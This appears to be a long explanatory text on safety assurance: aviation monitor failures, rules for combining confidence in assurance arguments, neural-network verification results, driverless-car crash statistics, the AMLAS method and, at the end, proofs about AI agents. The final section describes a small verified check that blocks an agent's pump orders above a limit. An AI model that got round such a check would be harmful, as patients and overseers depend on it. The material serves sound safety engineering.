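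A monitor that works perfectly can still fail to protect a system if it checks for the wrong condition. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer was giving the right commands, but a fault prevented them from reaching the pumps. A separate device was monitoring the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby guess that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They themselves would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have given a warning much earlier in the flight.

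In May 1997 an Airbus A300 stalled and rolled faster than 40 degrees a second. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll that fast as a sign of faulty data, so it raised an alarm. The alarm triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had met its requirements, so a proof that it did so would have succeeded.

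## Putting numbers on confidence in an argument

The top claim in the pump's assurance case is that fewer than 1 in 500 intensive care treatments lead to an overdose. An assessor who has read the whole case might be 90% confident that this claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby call a probability inside a claim internal and the assessor's confidence in the claim external.

Internal probabilities are part of the argument, as when engineers add the limits of 1 in 1,000 in the two main subclaims to get 1 in 500. That sum doesn't depend on how confident anyone is in the subclaims. An assessor who is 95% sure of one subclaim and only 90% sure of the other needs a separate calculation to work out how sure to be of the top claim.

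### Three subclaims and four answers

Bloomfield and Rushby's method starts at the bottom of the case. For each piece of evidence, the assessor estimates how probable the claim it supports is, given the measurements. Experts estimate how probable each assumption is. The assessor then works upwards one step at a time, combining confidence in the subclaims and multiplying the result by confidence in the sideclaim, the condition that must hold for the step to be sound. If the step itself is a little uncertain, the assessor also multiplies by confidence in the step. With 0.8 for a single subclaim, 0.9 for the sideclaim and 0.95 for the step, confidence in the parent claim (the claim above) is 0.684.

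Confidence in a parent claim is difficult to quantify when the claim has several subclaims. If an assessor's confidence in three subclaims is 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, the several rules Bloomfield and Rushby list for combining these figures give results from 0.55 to 0.997.

| Rule | Calculation | Confidence in the parent | When the rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | At least 0.55 | The parent needs every subclaim, and nobody knows how they are related |
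| Product | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 | The parent needs every subclaim, and they are independent |
| Average | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) / 3 | 0.85 | Each subclaim covers one of three equally likely situations, and only one will arise |
| Product of doubts | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 0.997 | Any one subclaim is enough, and the doubts are independent |

Suppose there are 100 possibilities, all equally likely given what the assessor knows, and the three subclaims are true in 90, 85 and 80 of them. If the parent claim needs every subclaim to be true, it is false in the 20 possibilities where the weakest subclaim is false, so confidence in it cannot exceed 0.80. Some subclaim is false in at most 10 + 15 + 20 = 45 possibilities, so all three are true in at least 55, which gives a lower limit of 0.55.

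The product falls between these limits. If the subclaims affect one another, the assessor can multiply conditional probabilities instead. For example, confidence in the second subclaim might be 0.89 if the first is true, and confidence in the third might be 0.95 if the first two are true. The result is 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95, or about 0.76.

An average of 0.85 is too high for a parent claim that needs all three subclaims, and too low for one that needs only one of them, since that parent would be true in at least 90 of the 100 possibilities. The average suits a claim that depends on one subclaim picked at random. Suppose a hospital will send its only pump to one of three wards, chosen at random, and each subclaim is that the pump would be safe in one of those wards. The assessor should be 85% confident that the pump will be safe where it ends up. If the hospital buys enough of these pumps for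 all three wards, the assessor can be at most 80% confident that they will be safe everywhere.

Bloomfield and Rushby use a weighted average for an argument about hazards. They attribute 60% of the risk to one hazard alone, 30% to another alone and 10% to everything else, and suppose 90%, 95% and 80% confidence, respectively, that the system deals with each. The weighted average is 90.5%, which could be a fair figure for confidence that the system will deal with the next hazard it meets. But people who call a system safe usually mean that it deals with all its hazards, and confidence in that is at most 80%, the lowest of the three figures.

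Earlier versions of Bloomfield and Rushby's method used only the product and the sum of doubts, the two rules that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied to a case about AI misuse. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, because the figure for the top claim is always very low. With 100 claims at 99% each, the product gives 37% confidence and the sum of doubts gives zero. However, 37% is correct if the top claim needs all 100 claims and the doubts about them are independent.

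### When a second method lowers confidence

Suppose developers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code, such as old debugging code, which a fault might cause to run. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine an assessor who is 95% confident of the claim from testing and 90% confident from static analysis. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, so confidence from both methods together is 99.5%.

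This step depends on a sideclaim that the two methods are different enough to fail independently. If the assessor is 90% confident of that, multiplying by this figure gives about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby interpret this as showing that a second method adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. On these figures, though, the second method lowers the score, and the developers could raise it by deleting the static analysis from the case.

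The drop comes from the multiplication, which gives the claim no chance of being true if the sideclaim is false. In fact, if the two methods tend to miss the same faults, the assessor still has the test results, and those support 95% confidence without any help from static analysis. The full calculation is

confidence = 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × (confidence if the sideclaim is false)

| Confidence in the claim if the sideclaim is false | Overall confidence |
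|---|---|
| 0%, as in simple multiplication | About 89.5% |
| 50%, as if the assessor knew nothing | About 94.5% |
| 95%, from testing alone | About 99% |

So 89.5% is the probability that the claim and the sideclaim are both true, and only a lower limit on the probability of the claim by itself. In *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) present their product rule as a lower limit for the same reason. They leave out every case in which a premise or a rule of inference is false, because they think the conclusion is then very unlikely to be true and its probability is hard to estimate. Leaving out those cases is reasonable when a conclusion has only one line of support, but here they could add up to 9.5 percentage points.

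Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, ask assessors to supply the missing figure at every step. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence*, argue that a failed sideclaim should leave the parent claim uncertain, not false. They mention a formula that uses 50% for this case, which gives the middle row of the table, but warn against it because the result would look more precise than the knowledge behind it. They prefer to label each claim true, false or uncertain and keep working on the argument until no claim is uncertain.

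The 99.5% is also questionable, because multiplying the doubts leaves out what the assessor believed beforehand. If the assessor was initially 50% sure that there was no unreachable code, Bayes' rule gives 99.4% for two independent results, which is almost the same. But if the assessor was already 90% sure, and is still 90% sure after seeing only the static analysis, they have learned nothing from it, and the right figure is the 95% from the tests.

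### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

An assessor might put confidence at 0.5 because there is strong evidence on both sides, or because there is none. Methods based on Dempster–Shafer theory distinguish these situations by dividing an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. An assessor with no evidence has an uncertainty of 1.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, work through an example with two sources of evidence about one hazard:

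| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Testing | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Both, by Dempster's rule | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Dempster's rule multiplies each part of one opinion by each part of the other. The products that pair belief from one source with disbelief from the other add up to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19. The rule discards this conflict and divides the remaining products by 0.81 so that they add up to 1. When neither source has any disbelief, the rule gives the same answer as the product of doubts.

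Discarding the conflict is risky in safety work, where a disagreement between two methods is often the most useful thing an assessor can learn. Researchers have proposed many other rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that nobody has settled the details. The two prefer to treat contrary evidence as a defeater before calculating anything. Herd and colleagues use a related system called subjective logic, which can turn counts of good and bad results into opinions. For example, eight good results and no bad ones give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. In *Certus* (2025), a language for assessing confidence, people describe confidence with fuzzy sets, which allow partial membership, and specify how it passes from one claim to the next.

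### Twelve methods and their counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed twelve proposed methods. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, five used Bayesian networks and one used weighted averages. Proposers had usually supported their method with a single example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway made small changes to these examples and got implausible answers from nine of the methods. For two others they had no worked example to reproduce, and the example for the last was unsuitable for this test.

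One of the Dempster–Shafer methods averages over hazards. With 21 hazards and good evidence about each, belief that the system has dealt with them all is 0.80. If someone entered the wrong premises into a theorem prover, so that the proof about one hazard shows nothing, belief falls only to 0.77. If the proof is sound but operating records show that another hazard is occurring far more often than its limit allows, belief falls only to 0.78. An assessor who saw only the overall figure would have no reason to look for a problem.

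This method's result also depends on how engineers count hazards. Graydon and Holloway took the version with the useless proof and merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence about it. They report that belief fell from 0.77 to 0.08, but they mistakenly divided by 21 when only three hazards were left. Dividing by three gives 0.56, so merging the hazards still lowers belief considerably.

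In a method based on Bayesian networks, 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete led to 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. With 99.9% confidence in the list, confidence in the system rose to 90.0%, and with 0.1% confidence in the list, it fell to 86.4%. As Graydon and Holloway say, nobody who completely distrusted the list of hazards would be 86% confident in the system.

They also criticise a method that multiplies confidence values, because small doubts about each of 20 hazards combine into a large doubt about the system. This objection is weaker, because if safety requires dealing with all 20 hazards, and confidence in each is 95% and independent of the others, overall confidence should be only 36%. Nešić and colleagues tried several of the counterexamples on their own product rule. It gave 0.81 with two hazards and 0.56 with twenty, and fell to about 0.06 when the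 evidence for one of the twenty was missing.

### Does checking the logic first solve the problem?

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these counterexamples could not arise in Assurance 2.0, because assessors calculate confidence only after judging the argument logically sound. An assessor who knew that a proof was useless, or who had 0.1% confidence in the list of hazards, would reject the argument before calculating confidence in it.

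This answers the extreme examples well, but it doesn't help with moderate doubts. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a system deals with each of 19 hazards and 80% confident about one more. The assessor might well accept all 20 claims, since Bloomfield and Rushby use subclaims at 80% in their own examples. The average is 98%, yet confidence that the system deals with all 20 hazards can't be more than 80%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that most methods, including their own, are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They suggest using the product and the sum of doubts as extra warning signs. The lowest figure among the subclaims that the parent needs would also reveal the problem.

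Bloomfield and Rushby's reply about counting hazards is less successful. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% have an average of 72.5%. If someone divides the stronger one into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived and say that each of the ten subclaims would deserve less confidence. They are right about a set of tests divided into ten, because each part contains fewer tests, but a claim about some of the hazards in a group is at least as likely to be true as a claim about all of them. A better reply is that the ten parts should share the original subclaim's weight, which keeps the average at 72.5%.

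Graydon and Holloway's main complaint was a lack of evidence, which checking the logic first doesn't fix. They found no trustworthy source for the figures assessors must enter, and only two of the twelve methods had any empirical support. For one, the support was an experiment on 31 students that used the same data to adjust and test the method. For the other, it was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway wanted to know whether different people reach similar figures for the same argument, and whether systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby support their new method with mathematics and worked examples, which can't establish either.

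### What the numbers are good for

Words and numbers can both mislead people. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates of risk, although engineers had serious concerns about how the space shuttle's seals would perform in the cold.

Even rough figures can show which doubts matter most. One formula that Bloomfield and Rushby give combines confidence in an argument with the risk if the argument is wrong. Suppose that if the pump's assurance case is right, 1 treatment in 1,000 leads to an overdose, and if it is wrong, 1 in 50 does. With 95% confidence in the case, the overall risk is

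0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00195

or about 1 in 500. Just over half of this comes from the 5% chance that the case is wrong. Even if the engineers improved the pump until the first term was zero, the risk would still be 1 in 1,000, so they should also look for ways to reduce the doubt about the case. The 5% and the 1 in 50 are both guesses, but the engineers can try other values and see whether the advice changes.

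Nešić and colleagues use software to do this for a whole argument. When they removed the evidence about one hazard, the software showed that better evidence for the claim about that hazard would raise the top figure most. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using the numbers to compare arguments and to decide how much evidence developers can omit when a failure would do less harm.

Using the top figure to decide whether a system is safe enough is harder. Graydon and Holloway complain that few of the methods give a clear rule for this, so it is unclear whether 80% is enough. Nešić and colleagues leave the threshold to future work, and suggest basing it on the figure for a system already known to be safe. Until then, an assessor can at least calculate the limits. If a parent claim needs all three subclaims, and confidence in them is 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, then confidence in the parent is between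 0.55 and 0.80. If the hospital would make the same decision at both ends of that range, nobody needs to find out how the subclaims are related.

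## Machine-learning components

The specification of the pump's limiter fits on one line, but a machine-learning component, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from a programmer's instructions, often has no specification at all. One example is the part of a driverless car that reports whether a camera picture shows a pedestrian. Even a tiny colour picture, 32 pixels by 32, is a list of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255, and there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ such lists. A proof would need a statement that picks out the lists that show a pedestrian, and nobody can write one, because people recognise pedestrians without knowing what rule they follow. Engineers therefore collect thousands of pictures, label them by hand and train a neural network to reproduce the labels.

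A proof also needs a mathematical model of the program, which is easy to get for a trained network because the network is already a long but fixed calculation. It multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats these steps many times. Researchers can prove that this calculation has a property, as long as they can write the property down.

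### What people prove instead

The usual substitute is local robustness. Take one picture *x*₀ and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at *x*₀ if

for every picture *x* in which each number differs from *x*₀ by at most ε, the network gives *x* the same label as *x*₀

Local robustness matters because an attacker can sometimes make a network change its label for a picture by altering the picture so slightly that people hardly notice. If ε is 2, a picture of 3,072 numbers has up to 10²¹⁴⁷ variants, so a proof covers far more of them than testing could. But the proof does not cover the new picture if a pedestrian takes one step to the left, because many of the numbers change by much more than 2. Local robustness also does not show that the label is right. A network that labelled every picture "pedestrian" would be locally robust everywhere, just as the always-zero limiter never exceeded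 *M*.

Engineers can write better specifications when a network's inputs and outputs have plain meanings. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues describe several in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise pilots which way to turn to avoid another aircraft, and researchers check ten properties of that advice. Another network predicts how long an aircraft part will last. Engineers can require its prediction to stay within a given range whenever the sensor readings are within given ranges.

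Limits on a controller's output are the easiest properties to specify. Suppose the pump's makers add a network that proposes a flow rate from the patient's heart rate and blood pressure. "The proposed rate is never above *M*" is a complete specification of the limit, and a verifier could try to prove it. The makers could also leave the old limiter between the network and the motor. The limiter's three-step proof holds for any request, so it would still hold if the network were retrained. Neither proof would show that the proposed rate is good for the patient.

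### A proof by interval bounds

Most verifiers calculate limits on what a network can output. A very small network shows how. It has two inputs and uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

Let *x*₁ be between 1 and 1.2, and *x*₂ between 0.5 and 0.7. The claim is that *y* exceeds 0.85.

1. *x*₁ + *x*₂ is between 1.5 and 1.9.
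2. *x*₁ − *x*₂ is between 0.3 and 0.7.
3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
4. Therefore *y* is at least 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8.

This doesn't prove the claim, although the claim is true. The last step combines the smallest sum, where *x*₁ is 1, with the largest difference, where *x*₁ is 1.2, and *x*₁ can't have both values at once. Splitting the range of *x*₁ in half reduces the error.

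| Range of *x*₁ | Smallest *x*₁ + *x*₂ | Largest *x*₁ − *x*₂ | *y* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 1 to 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 to 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Every permitted *x*₁ is in one of the two halves, so *y* is always at least 0.9, which proves the claim. With *k* equal pieces the bound is 1 − 0.2/*k*, so proving that *y* exceeds 0.999 would take more than 200 pieces. Splitting inputs soon becomes infeasible for pictures, because halving each of 3,072 ranges once gives 2³⁰⁷² combinations.

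The best tools keep track of formulas as well as ranges. Here both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, so *y* is (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = 2*x*₂, which can't be below 1, and no splitting is necessary. When a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, the tool encloses the function between straight lines. If the bound is too loose, the tool treats the positive and negative cases separately. Fifty such ReLUs could mean 2⁵⁰ cases, though good tools usually avoid most of them. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

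### What verifiers can do now

Researchers compare verification tools in a yearly competition. In each instance, a tool has a limited time to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample, an input for which the property fails. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It also won in 2025, when it solved 2,575 instances from a smaller set of benchmarks.

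| What the networks do | Parameters | Instances | Proved by the winner | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise pilots how to avoid a collision (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classify sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Plan the output of power stations | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Sort pictures into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

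When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties, some took days and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per property. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters and takes images of 150,528 numbers as input, though some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change. The largest language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

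The overall success rate of 94% is a poor guide to whether the next network someone wants to verify can be verified. The teams vote on which benchmarks count, and the people who propose benchmarks often remove instances that are too easy. For the 100-class pictures, for example, they left out instances that a simple method could already verify.

Certified accuracy is more informative. It is the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier can also prove local robustness. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six networks with methods designed to make such proofs possible. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the best network for ε = 2 labelled 83.5% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. For ε = 8, a similar network had scores of 57.2% and 35.5%. Networks trained just for accuracy label more than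 95% of these pictures correctly, so a company that wanted the proofs would have to accept many more ordinary mistakes. Kaulen also built a new benchmark from 60 properties of the six networks, ranging from ones that α,β-CROWN had solved within ten seconds to ones it had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN left 22 of the 60 unsolved.

The sentence classifiers have a specification gap because the property checked only approximates the intended one, which is that rewordings of a sentence get the same label. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which are treated as the coordinates of a point. The researchers reworded a sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting points, and tried to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence,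 so a counterexample might never occur in use. A rewording that nobody tried may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

A verifier is also part of the trusted base, and several gave wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues count 94 results from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Vibecheck, which came second, had none and solved 3,108 instances. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. The organisers usually detect a false "proved" only when another tool finds a counterexample, so a mistake that every tool shares could go unnoticed. To guard against this, they use some networks with known answers, including one benchmark in which every property is false. They would eventually like tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

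Even a correct verifier may model the network's arithmetic slightly wrongly, because many verifiers assume exact numbers, while computers round. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Rounding is more likely to invalidate a proof that one label outscores another by a millionth than a proof with a comfortable margin.

### Networks that control machines

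A network that controls a machine affects its own later inputs. For example, if the network brakes a car, its next speed reading will be lower. To prove properties of the machine's behavior, a tool starts from a range of possible states and bounds the network's output over that range. It then bounds the states the machine could physically reach before the network acts again, and repeats the process for each step. Any overestimate in one step enlarges the range for the next.

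Sasaki and colleagues report on four tools and 12 such problems. One is a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons, units that each compute a sum and apply a function to it. When the car in front brakes suddenly, the controller has to keep a safe distance for five seconds. All four tools proved that it does, each in less than four seconds. But according to the benchmark's equations, the car in front would still be moving at about 70% of its original speed after five seconds, and the proofs don't cover the rest of the braking.

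None of the controllers had more than a thousand neurons, and the tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025. In a 40-second spacecraft docking problem, simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but no tool could prove it. The range of possible states computed by one tool grew too wide to be useful. Another tool could prove safety only after its developers halved the range of starting speeds.

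Training can make these proofs much easier. On a navigation task, the tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify an ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on ranges of states instead of single points.

Timing assumptions can also change the result of a verification. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into the required position when it acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, and in that model the same controller fails. Both results can be correct for their own models, so an engineer has to find out which model matches the machine.

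The cruise controller receives the distance to the car in front as a number, and its proof assumes that the number is right. In a real car, the distance might come from a camera and another network, which brings back the problem of specifying pictures. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem for a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. They trained a second network to generate the picture a camera would take from a given position and heading, with two more numbers to represent changes in the surroundings. They then joined the two networks into one with only four inputs. The competition's winner solved all 60 instances of this benchmark and proved 59 of the properties. However, the proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, which may not include, for example, a wet runway at dusk.

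### When use differs from the tests

Without a full specification, engineers rely heavily on test pictures that people have labelled, with the labels serving as the test oracle. If the pictures are a random sample of what the car will encounter, the statistics used for the pump's tests also apply to a network, because they don't depend on how the system was built.

Distribution shift means that the inputs in use come from a different distribution from the inputs in training and testing. In reliability engineering, this is a change in the operational profile. Sometimes only the frequencies of different kinds of input change. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 by day and 1 in 50 at night. If 5% of the test pictures are night scenes, it misses about 0.2% of pedestrians in the test. On a shuttle bus that does 90% of its driving at night, it would miss about 1.8%, roughly nine times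 the test rate. Engineers who had measured day and night separately could calculate this before the bus went into service.

They can't do the same for kinds of input that the tests never included. Kaulen and colleagues report that a network trained on German road signs recognised 96.5% of German test signs, but 88.2% of Belgian ones and 81.5% of Chinese ones, even though the comparison used only types of sign that also exist in the German set. Its error rate was therefore more than three times as high on Belgian signs and more than five times as high on Chinese ones, and the size of these increases could not have been predicted from the German test.

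A local robustness proof helps a little here by extending a correct test result to every picture within ε of the tested one. This covers slight camera noise, but not the much larger differences between German and Belgian signs.

### What driverless miles can show

The companies that run driverless cars can count crashes in real use, which avoids many of the problems with test pictures. When few such cars existed, Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how long this would take. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure formula, 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse requires

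ln 20 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, has now driven about that far without anyone at the wheel. It counts more than 270 million miles through June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Earlier comparisons covered far fewer miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a study of the first 7.1 million miles, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises one that used insurance claims.

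| Driverless miles | What the study counted | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
| 25.3 million | Insurance claims for injuries | 92% |
| 270 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% |
| 270 million | Crashes with a serious injury or a death | 95% |

The evidence about injuries is strong. Waymo says its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

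A poor choice of human benchmark could exaggerate the benefit, but the insurance study makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. It used different records and adjusted its benchmark for where people lived. Waymo's injury claims were still 90% lower than those for recent cars with modern driver-assistance systems. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* points out that calculating a crash rate requires the operator's mileage. These results therefore can't support a claim about a company that doesn't publish its mileage.

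Deaths are much harder to assess. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At those rates, human drivers would cause about three or four deaths in 270 million miles. If driverless cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, and deaths occurred independently, the chance of seeing only a few would be:

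| Deaths in 270 million miles | If the true rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles | If the true rate is 1.4 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2% |
| One or none | 20% | 11% |
| Two or fewer | 43% | 27% |

One or two deaths would turn fairly good evidence of an improvement into weak evidence. The headline figure of 95% combines deaths with serious injuries, which are far more common, so it doesn't show how much deaths alone have fallen. Deaths have probably fallen too, since most things that prevent serious injuries also prevent deaths, but the size of the reduction could be quite different. A fleet would need to drive nearly 1.4 billion miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below a fifth of the human rate. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace it would need more than five further years.

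The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark. It includes fast rural roads, whereas Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. If human drivers kill fewer people per mile on those roads, Waymo needs even more miles to show an improvement. Waymo's own injury comparisons do use a benchmark for surface streets.

Driverless cars can also fail together in a way that human drivers don't, because all the cars in a fleet may run the same software. A fault in one update could affect thousands of them on the same day, and the miles driven before the update would not have revealed it. A good record in Phoenix is also little evidence of safety in a city with heavy snow, which is another case of distribution shift. A company can reduce both risks by trying an update or a new city with a few cars first, much as a new type of airliner builds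 up its record while few are flying.

### An assurance case for a learned component

An assurance case for a car that uses a neural network has to connect evidence about the network to a claim about the whole car. In 2021 Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published a method for this, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It has six stages, each with a template for part of the argument.

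| Stage | What the engineers have to argue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | They know what the component does in the system and how it could contribute to harm | A missed pedestrian could lead to a collision on a city street |
| Requirements | If the component meets its requirements, it does its share in keeping the system safe | The detector must find a pedestrian in time for the car to stop |
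| Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | The pictures include wheelchair users, and a second person has checked the labels |
| Training | The type of network and the way they trained it suit the requirements | The engineers compared several networks on pictures kept out of training |
| Verification | The finished network meets its requirements on data its developers have not used | A separate team tests it on new pictures and tries to prove local robustness |
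| Deployment | It still meets them inside the real system | The car has the same camera as in the tests, and stops if fog gets too thick |

It is easy to make a mistake at the requirements stage. Suppose the car takes ten pictures a second and can still stop in time if the detector finds a pedestrian in any of the first five. If it misses 10% of pedestrians in single pictures, and the misses are independent, it misses one five times in a row with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But somebody in dark clothes is hard to see in all five pictures. Say that 1% of pedestrians are hard, and the detector misses them in 80% of pictures. To keep the overall miss rate at 10%, it must miss the others in about 9.3%. The chance of five misses in a row is then

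0.99 × 0.093⁵ + 0.01 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.0033

or about 1 in 300. Two detectors with the same accuracy on single pictures can therefore differ in safety by a factor of more than 300. The requirement has to be about whole encounters with pedestrians, and the test data have to consist of encounters too.

The claim that the data are complete resembles the claim that the pump's list of hazards was complete. Engineers can list ages, clothing, postures and weather, and count the pictures of each, but they can't show that the list includes everything that matters on the road. The claim is easier to support if the car may drive only on certain streets, below a certain speed and in clear weather, because the data then need to cover only those conditions. The car must then detect when it is leaving them, for example with a simple monitor that measures visibility, and must have a safe way to stop.

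Retraining a car's neural network can change every parameter, so earlier test results and proofs apply to a network the car no longer uses. Engineers can rerun the tests and the verifier overnight, but they can't repeat the road testing that quickly.

Standards for road vehicles now address many of the same problems. ISO 26262, the main one for electronics and software, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake. A detector can miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning in this sense, because the computer correctly carries out the calculation that training produced. ISO 21448, published in 2022, therefore covers harm caused when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. Developers who follow it look for dangerous situations they don't yet know about, as well as dealing with known ones. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance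 for AI components, including how to manage data and build an assurance argument. UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case for the whole driverless vehicle.

None of these documents sets a maximum number of missed pedestrians, so the company has to propose and defend one. If it chose "fewer injuries per mile than human drivers cause", Waymo's crash record would be direct evidence for the top claim in the cities where its cars already drive. For a new city or a new network, the company would have to rely more on the test pictures, the proofs and the argument that connects them.

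## Proofs about the actions of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as files, programs and websites. A proof about an agent could be about the language model itself, the code it writes, or the software that allows or blocks the model's proposed actions.

| Subject of the proof | Example of a property | Can engineers prove it today? |
|---|---|---|
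| The language model | It never recommends a harmful dose | No, only much narrower properties |
| Code that the model writes | The limiter outputs min(*r*, *M*) | Yes, if someone can write the specification |
| The software between the model and its tools | No order above *M* gets through to the pump | Yes, for rules that compare recorded data |

### Why the model is the hard part

One obstacle is the size of the models. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, points out that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Engineers could easily prove that the probabilities a model gives to possible next words lie between 0 and 1, but that proof wouldn't give a hospital reason to trust the model.

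Faster tools would not be enough, because nobody has a specification for the properties that matter most. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the requirement that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the recipient and the world. Engineers could instead require that the model never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

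Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that these limits are fundamental, partly because even simplified forms of checking what an AI system's output means are NP-complete. That result alone is not decisive, since verifying neural networks is also NP-complete and tools still often succeed at it, but the missing specification is a more serious obstacle.

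Engineers can verify model-written code like any other program, as with lean-zip. For some tasks, verified code could replace the model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who can program a method for steering rockets, but not the method they use to recognise their own mother. Tasks that people can do but can't program, such as recognising a face, still need a learned model.

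The software between a model and its tools can be very small. A theorem about that software can cover every action that any model might propose, so nobody needs to understand how the model chooses its actions.

### An agent that drafts pump orders

Suppose a hospital lets an agent read patients' records and draft orders for their pumps. The hospital, the patients and the figures are invented. Each order contains a patient number, a drug, a flow rate *r* and a short explanation for the nurse. A small program called the check looks up the maximum rate *M* for that patient number and then runs:

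if *r* ≤ *M* then send the order to the pump, else reject it

The theorem is:

For every order, if the check sends it to the pump, then *r* ≤ *M*.

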